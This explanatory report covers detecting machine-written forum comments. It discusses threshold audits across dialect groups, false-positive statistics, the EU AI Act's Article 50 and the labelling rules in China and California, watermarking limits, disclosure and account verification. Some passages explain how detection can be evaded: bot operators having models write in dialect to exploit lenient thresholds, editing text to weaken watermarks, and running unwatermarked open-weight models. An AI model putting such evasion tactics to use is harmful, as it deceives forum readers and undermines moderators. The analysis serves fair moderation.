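3. **Collect comments that people certainly wrote.** Recent posts cannot replace archived or supervised ones. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero 8.9%, and nobody can say how many of those flags were errors.
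4. **Limit each person to one or two comments.** If ten people wrote 300 comments, the test mostly measures the styles of those ten.
5. **Set the threshold on half of the comments.** Sort them by score. With 1,000 comments and a target of 1% false positives, place the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score, so that the detector flags ten.
6. **Test the threshold on the other half.** Put each person's comments entirely in one half. For every group, report the number of comments, the number of false flags and the highest false-positive rate that the result allows.
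7. **Measure the detection rate for each group too**, using machine-written comments in the same dialect or language mixture.
8. **Repeat the audit** after every update to the detector, and whenever the community changes noticeably.

The best evidence for setting a threshold on local text comes from Kazakh. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one public detector, used as released, wrongly flagged 81.4% of human passages. Zero-shot detectors with thresholds set on Kazakh human text, targeting a 1% false-positive rate, wrongly flagged 0.6 to 1.4% of held-out human passages but missed much of the machine text. One classifier trained on Kazakh still wrongly flagged 7.6% of human test passages at the default threshold of 0.5, so training on local text did not replace setting the threshold.

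#### How many comments the audit needs

If a detector wrongly flags none of 300 human comments from a group, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate for that group is below 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no false flags would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. In general, zero false flags in n comments supports a rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

The audit needs more comments if it finds some false flags.

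| False flags found | Human comments needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Three false flags in 300 human-written comments is an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. With only 50 comments, a detector with a true rate of 4% would still produce no false flags 13% of the time.

A moderator can also work backwards from the precision that the forum wants. Rearranging the formula for precision P gives

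f = b × d × (1 − P) / ((1 − b) × P).

For a precision of 95% at a base rate of 5% and a detection rate of 40%, the false-positive rate must be at most 0.11%. Confirming that would take about 2,700 human comments from each group with no false flags. A threshold that strict would also lower the detection rate, so the false-positive rate would have to be even lower. Few communities can collect that many comments, which is a good reason not to remove a comment because of a single flag.

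#### Comparing the groups

*Who Gets Flagged?* recommends that watermark tests report, at minimum, false-positive and false-negative rates for each group, at fixed thresholds, with sample sizes and confidence intervals. This standard suits any detector. A single accuracy figure mixes the harm to wrongly flagged writers with the harm of letting machine-written text pass. The paper reviews seven watermark benchmarks for text, images, video and audio, and only one, for audio, reports results by demographic group.

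The choice of which rates to compare also affects whether a detector appears fair. In their audit of eleven languages, Nemecek and colleagues compare detection rates using the four-fifths rule from US anti-discrimination practice, which treats a group as disadvantaged if its rate is below 80% of the best group's. The same rule would miss the dialect community in the first example if applied to the share of human comments that a detector correctly leaves alone. That share is 96% for dialect writers and 99% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.97, although dialect writers are four times as likely to be falsely accused. Comparing the false-positive rates, 4% and 1%, shows the disparity.

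Reviewers should judge flagged comments before they see the detector's result, because a reviewer who already knows about the flag is a poor check on it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a finding by Zhu et al. (2024) that the label "AI" affects people's evaluation of a text more than the text itself does.

### Separate thresholds for each group

If an audit finds that false-positive rates differ between groups, one remedy is to give each group its own threshold. How well this works depends on why the rates differ.

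Suppose human and machine scores follow normal curves with the same spread, and the detector has the error rates from the first example. Human comments in the dialect then score about 0.57 standard deviations higher on average than other human comments. Assume also that machine-written comments have the same score distribution in both groups. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Dialect: false positives | Dialect: detection | Others: false positives | Others: detection |
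|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 4% | 40% | 1% | 40% |
| A separate threshold for the dialect | 1% | 20% | 1% | 40% |
| One stricter threshold for everyone | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 20% |

In a stream of 10,000 dialect comments, the separate threshold cuts the number wrongly flagged from 380 to 95, but it also halves the number of machine-written comments the detector catches. Precision rises from 34% to about 52%, still below the 68% for everyone else. The separate threshold would close this gap only if machine-written comments in the dialect also scored 0.57 higher, in which case the detector would catch 40% of them.

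Smirnov proves a related limit for shared thresholds. If a detector's decision depends only on how typical a text is, choosing a detection rate sets the threshold, which sets every group's false-positive rate. Rescaling every group's scores in the same way cannot equalize those rates without making the detector no better than guessing. In the watermark audit, separate thresholds for each language also rarely helped much.

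The main objection is that the platform must know which group a comment belongs to before scoring it. *Who Gets Flagged?* raises this as a privacy concern, because it requires classifying users by demographic background. Guessing the group from the text brings back the errors that the audit procedure avoids. People also move between groups, and the writer of comment B may use standard English an hour later.

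A bot operator could also exploit separate thresholds. In the example, a machine-written comment is half as likely to be caught if the platform treats it as dialect, so an operator who learns this would have the model write in dialect. A larger share of dialect comments would then be machine-written, and moderators might come to distrust the people the lenient threshold was meant to protect.

The stricter shared threshold avoids both problems, because the forum doesn't have to classify anyone and nobody gains an advantage by writing in dialect. But it lowers the detection rate for everyone from 40% to 20%. A forum could also set one threshold for each channel, based on the comments people post there. This needs no information about individuals, but it doesn't protect someone who writes in Singlish in a channel where almost everybody else uses standard English.

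## What labelling and watermarking rules can do for comments

A moderator who sets a threshold is still guessing from the wording whether a machine wrote a comment. Labelling laws instead require the company that runs a language model, or the person who publishes its output, to disclose that a machine produced it. The European Union, China and California all have such laws, but they do little for comments as short as the four samples.

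### The EU's transparency rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and three of its duties concern text. It distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and deployers, who use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

| Duty | Who has it | What they must do | Main exceptions |
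|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Providers | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Marking | Providers | Mark output in a machine-readable way and make the mark detectable | Standard editing and other minor changes to a person's text |
| Labelling | Deployers | Visibly label text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

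The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Lawmakers changed the timetable for marking just before it took effect, publishing an amending regulation on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Systems that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while newer ones had to mark their output from the start, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The marking duty has therefore covered every generative system on the EU market only since 2 December. Lawmakers did not extend the deadline for the other two duties. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide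 turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signing it is voluntary, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

### Why a ten-word comment needs no mark

The code requires a watermark in "free-form text", meaning plain characters such as those in a chat window, only above 200 tokens, or about 150 words according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. It exempts shorter text because watermarks there are often unreliable. The law firm Freshfields notes that the final version added the 200-token figure. All four sample comments are far shorter than that.

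The 200-token limit shows what "technically feasible" means in practice. Under the AI Act, marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other providers' systems only as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission considers a method feasible if current technology can deliver it for that kind of content, whatever the individual provider's resources. Providers do not have to use experimental methods, but they must keep up as accepted methods improve. A reliable watermark for 50-token texts could therefore extend the duty to many more comments without a new law. The code's drafters expect the limit to fall.

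OpenAI's own figures suggest that its text watermark would go undetected in most short comments. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI detects about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target of 1% false positives. If scores follow a normal curve and every token carries the same evidence, OpenAI would detect the watermark in about 9% of 20-token comments and 5% of comments as short as comment A ("nah this album slaps fr, no skips 😭").

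The guidelines separately exempt very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, from the marking duty. Comment A is longer than these examples, so the duty may cover it, although a provider that follows the code doesn't have to watermark it. A provider that hasn't signed the code has to justify its choices to the authorities in some other way.

The labelling duty doesn't cover most comments either. It doesn't apply to private individuals, even when they post on social media. It also doesn't apply to short texts that convey no knowledge, opinions or facts, which would exclude comment D ("Great point! I totally agree with this 🙌").

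The disclosure duty, by contrast, has no minimum length, and a single exchange is enough to trigger it. The guidelines list "AI bots on social networks and media" among the systems it covers. The notice must be visible to the people concerned, so a watermark or a line in the terms of service isn't enough. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on someone's behalf, must also disclose whom it is acting for. A bot that answers a user with comment A has to identify itself as AI, but the duty doesn't apply to a person who pastes the same words from a chatbot, because a human is then passing on the output.

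The four cases that separated wording, account and intent at the start show how Article 50 divides responsibility.

| Case | Duties under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| An expert writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it | None if the expert posts privately; the guidelines also exempt translations from marking |
| A forum's bot posts a reminder that a moderator wrote | None if the bot only follows fixed rules, since it is then not an AI system |
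| A paid promoter types a fake customer's praise by hand | None, though consumer law may forbid it |
| A network of bots posts generated comments to look like ordinary users | The bots must identify themselves as AI, and their operator must label text that informs the public on matters of public interest |

The rules are strictest for the operators least likely to obey them. The rules also cover operators outside the EU that aim comments at readers there, but the authorities would have to find those operators before enforcing them.

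### China and California

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further on text. Chatbots and writing tools must show a visible notice in the generated text or in the interface around it, and providers must put a hidden label in the metadata of files. The measures encourage watermarks without requiring them, and they set no minimum text length. A provider may leave out the visible notice at a user's request if it keeps records for at least six months and makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling.

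Chinese users must also declare generated content when they post it, and platforms must check for labels. A platform marks a post as generated if it finds the hidden label, as possibly generated if the poster declares it, and as suspected if it finds only a visible label or other traces of generation. A plain-text comment has no metadata to hold a hidden label. If it also has no declaration or visible label, the platform can judge it only by its wording, and a "suspected" tag would be no more reliable than a text detector.

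California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text. It applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users, and it requires them to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. A 2025 amendment postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. "Technically feasible" has a narrower role in this act, where it limits how much information the hidden disclosure must contain.

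An older Californian law on bots is more relevant to comments. Since 2019, it has forbidden using an automated account to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It applies to comments of any length because it depends on the account and the intent rather than the wording.

### Comment A on its way to a platform

Suppose someone in the EU asks a chatbot for a casual remark about a new album and pastes the result, comment A, into a Reddit thread. A moderator could in principle use four kinds of signal to tell where it came from.

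| Signal | After copying | After changing "fr" to "for real" | What a moderator could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached metadata | Lost | Lost | Nothing |
| Visible label | Lost, unless it is part of the text and the poster copies it | Same | Only what the poster chooses to leave in |
| Watermark, if the provider adds one | Intact | Damaged | Almost nothing, because the comment has about nine tokens |
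| Provider's log of outputs | Intact, since it stays with the provider | An exact search fails | Whether the model has ever produced these words, if the provider answers |

The code requires signed metadata for text in containers such as PDF or Word documents. Plain text cannot carry this metadata, so a sentence copied out of a labelled document loses its label.

The visible label on a chatbot's page shows the person chatting that they are dealing with an AI, but it isn't copied with the answer. A notice inside the text, as Chinese rules allow, stays there until the poster deletes it.

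Of these signals, only a watermark is in the words themselves. It survives copying, but not much editing. Rijo reports that changing a quarter of the words in a 200-token passage cuts OpenAI's detection rate from about 80% to 17%. Assuming a normal distribution, the watermark signal has then lost more than half its strength. Changing "fr" in comment A alters one word in seven, and in a scheme such as SynthID-Text it also disturbs the scores of the next four tokens.

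Watermarks are becoming more common, though. Anthropic will use a version of SynthID-Text in future Claude models and plans to add it to earlier ones, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Rijo reported in October 2026 that OpenAI would mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks. According to the report, developers who use OpenAI's models through the API could opt in, but the operator of a deceptive bot has no reason to do so.

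A log is the only signal that could work for a comment of nine tokens. A provider that keeps its outputs can search them for the exact words. How much a match proves depends on how common the words are. If a model gives a phrase with probability p each time it writes a short reply, a log of N replies contains the phrase with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the log holds a million replies. If the model writes comment D once in 100,000 replies, the log almost certainly contains it, so anyone who types those words by hand would match. If it writes comment A once in a billion replies, the chance of an accidental match is about 0.1%, so a match would be strong evidence that the model wrote it. Logs therefore work well for unusual comments but not for stock phrases.

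The code makes logging optional, and Freshfields notes that an earlier draft had required it "where necessary". Logging raises a privacy objection because a log that anyone can query records what people ask a chatbot to write, including messages they never post. The code limits logs to outputs, gives users control over what providers keep, and requires deletion once a log has served its purpose. Each of these safeguards also makes the log less complete. A moderator would have to query every provider, and people who run an open model on their own computer leave no log with anyone.

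### What platforms do

The AI Act does not treat a platform as a deployer merely because it carries other people's machine-written posts. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and help users find them, but Article 50 doesn't require platforms to look for unmarked text. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections, and the Commission expects marks to help with this.

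Reddit's best-documented measures, the human check for bot-like accounts and the "App" label, depend on how accounts behave, while individual communities and their volunteers judge the wording. *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Reddit turned to AI tools of its own in July 2026. Such tools have far more information if they combine an account's posts, timing and history than if they score each comment alone.

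Meta's public commitments mostly concern pictures and video. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Reinisch (2026) gives the growing realism of AI-generated media as the reason for the company's policy and mentions a demonstration tool that checks whether Meta AI made an image. Meta's classifier for popular posts doesn't check comment text either.

### Watermarks with shared detectors

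Some people want the law to require watermarks in all generated text and to give platforms a common way to test for them. In theory this would protect dialect writers, since a watermark test doesn't depend on style. The code already takes a step toward this by requiring its signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for instance through a common query method, a readable signpost in the text that points to the right detector, or a joint service.

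*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that without technical baselines, independent audits and enforcement, watermarking risks becoming "a symbol of oversight rather than a mechanism of accountability". The code and the Act meet part of this demand, since authorities can ask for test results and impose fines. But the code sets no minimum detection rate, makes outside testers optional, and lets companies use their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist. Companies must test content of varying length and diversity, but the code's reliability measure doesn't mention languages or dialects. A provider could therefore report one pooled figure that hides gaps as large as those Nemecek and colleagues found between languages.

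The main objection is that anyone who wants to deceive can use an open-weight model, one whose files people can download and run themselves. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems but exempts a model published only as a component. A company that builds its own bot on such a model becomes a provider and must mark the output, but it can simply leave the watermark out. The rules may still help with long posts, because many people use the big companies' chatbots and plenty of deceivers are careless, like the bot operators whose accounts posted ChatGPT's refusals. They don't help with comments under 200 tokens, which even the big companies don't have to watermark.

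ArentFox Schiff raises a different objection, that a watermark sometimes makes a model choose a less precise word. How much this matters depends on the watermarking method. Google tested SynthID-Text on about 20 million Gemini responses and found no measurable loss of quality.

Access to the detectors is also in dispute. The code lets companies restrict tests of watermarks in plain text to verified experts, because the results can mislead. Its list of experts includes regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations, but doesn't mention volunteer moderators or people accused of posting machine-written text. OpenAI is giving researchers access first, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Open access would help people remove the mark, and many users would take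 a weak result as proof, but restricted access stops accused commenters from checking the evidence.

### Disclosure by the poster

A forum can ask people to say when they have used a model. Often only the poster knows, and the rule can apply to comments of any length, in any language and from any model. Each community can also choose which uses the rule covers, which is useful because r/WritingPrompts and r/AskHistorians object to different ones.

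An obvious objection to disclosure rules is that deceivers will ignore them, so the burden falls on honest people. People writing in a second language may be hurt most, because readers tend to judge a text more harshly once it has an "AI" label, even if the model only translated it. A forum could limit this harm by exempting translation, grammar correction and minor polishing, as the Commission's guidelines do for marking, while still requiring disclosure of answers that a model composed. It is hard to apply the same exemption to watermarks, since the same chatbot both corrects and composes, and a provider that marks all its longer output will also mark exempt text.

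A disclosure rule can still be useful against people who ignore it. A moderator who finds other evidence that a model wrote a comment, such as a chatbot's refusal left in the text, can act on the failure to disclose without having to prove that using a model was wrong.

### Verifying accounts or people

Account checks test whether a person controls the account. Reddit applies them only to accounts whose behaviour looks automated, so most users are not checked. A stricter version would require everyone to prove that they are a unique person before commenting.

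This threatens anonymity, which matters to people who discuss their health, their employer or their government. Supporters reply that an independent body could issue a digital credential that lets a platform confirm a user is human without learning who they are. But users would have to trust the issuer, and anyone without the right documents or device could be shut out.

Proof of personhood also doesn't show whether a person wrote a comment, since a verified person can paste in chatbot replies or rent out the account. Verification does make large bot networks more expensive, because every account needs a real person behind it.

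The burden of identification could fall on machines instead. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that AI agents could carry electronic credentials that state what they are and on whose authority they act, stored in the digital identity wallets that the EU is introducing. Honest operators could adopt this without reducing ordinary commenters' privacy, but it would not identify bots that pretend to be people.

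Under the guidelines, marks should record how a text was produced but not who requested it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This conflicts with watermarks that hide a message identifying the user, as the 24-bit scheme of Janas and colleagues could. Such a watermark would help trace bot networks but would also let governments trace dissidents.

### Acting on coordinated behaviour

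A platform can also ignore wording and look for signs that accounts are acting together, such as shared links, matching hours of activity, and a sudden interest in the same subject. This method can catch paid staff who type every word themselves, doesn't need a watermark, and doesn't treat dialect as grounds for suspicion.

A rule against coordination alone would also silence real supporters. Members of a union or a fan club may post similar messages within an hour because somebody asked them to. A careful rule would therefore target deception about who is posting, such as one operator posting as fifty invented people, and would require evidence beyond similar messages. Outsiders can rarely check this evidence, because only the platform sees login records and payment details. Platforms could address this by giving independent researchers access to data about the networks they remove.

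This approach misses a single user who posts ChatGPT's answers. Many forums can accept this, since one such person does limited harm and moderators can deal with the quality of the answers. Moderating for quality isn't enough on a forum for human writing, such as r/WritingPrompts, because its rule is about the wording itself. Such a forum has to rely on disclosure and trust.

### What a score for one comment can justify

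How certain a moderator must be depends on what happens next. Let P be the probability that a flagged comment is machine-written, B the benefit of acting when the flag is right and C the harm of acting when it is wrong. Acting does more good than harm if P × B is greater than (1 − P) × C, which means that

P > C / (B + C).

P must exceed 95% if wrongly punishing a person is 19 times as bad as a correct removal is good. If the only action is to have a moderator look at the account, and a wasted look is half as bad as a useful one is good, P must exceed only 33%.

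In the earlier forum example, with a base rate of 5%, 68% of flagged comments were machine-written, but only 34% were if the members wrote in a dialect that triggers more false alarms. Both figures are high enough to justify a closer look at a flagged comment, though the second only barely, and neither is close to high enough to justify a penalty.

A human reviewer adds little by rereading a flagged comment. The crowd workers who judged GPT-4o's tweets were right 61.2% of the time. If a reviewer is that accurate on both human and machine comments and makes mistakes independently of the detector, their agreement with the flag raises the probability that the comment is machine-written from 34% to only about 45%, or from 68% to about 77%. A reviewer who has already seen the flag will add even less. The reviewer needs new evidence, such as the account's other posts, their timing or the poster's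 reply to a question.

The table applies this to the uses that a platform or forum might consider.

| Use of the score | Can the measurements support it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the share of machine-written comments in a large stream | Yes, roughly | Publish the error rates, measured on similar recent comments |
| Noticing an unusual thread | Yes | Treat the result as evidence about the thread, not about any one commenter |
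| Deciding which accounts a person checks first | Yes | The reviewer looks beyond the wording, and the flag alone has no consequences |
| Restricting an account | Only with other evidence | Use many posts, evidence of behaviour and a human decision |
| Publicly tagging one comment as AI | No | A tag also harms the writer if it is wrong |
| Removing one comment or banning its author automatically | No | No detector tested on short comments has shown a low enough false-positive rate for every group |

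The code's drafters similarly judged that forensic detection, which works without a watermark, was not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Companies may offer it as an extra and may restrict the results to verified experts.

Any rule that attaches consequences to a flag also needs an appeal. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a comment, and it bars all but the smallest from using software alone to decide complaints. An appeal over a ten-word comment can't reasonably require the commenter to prove they wrote it. Few people keep drafts of comments that short, and a negative watermark test wouldn't show that a person wrote it. The platform should have to produce the evidence, and if it has only a detection score, it should restore the comment.
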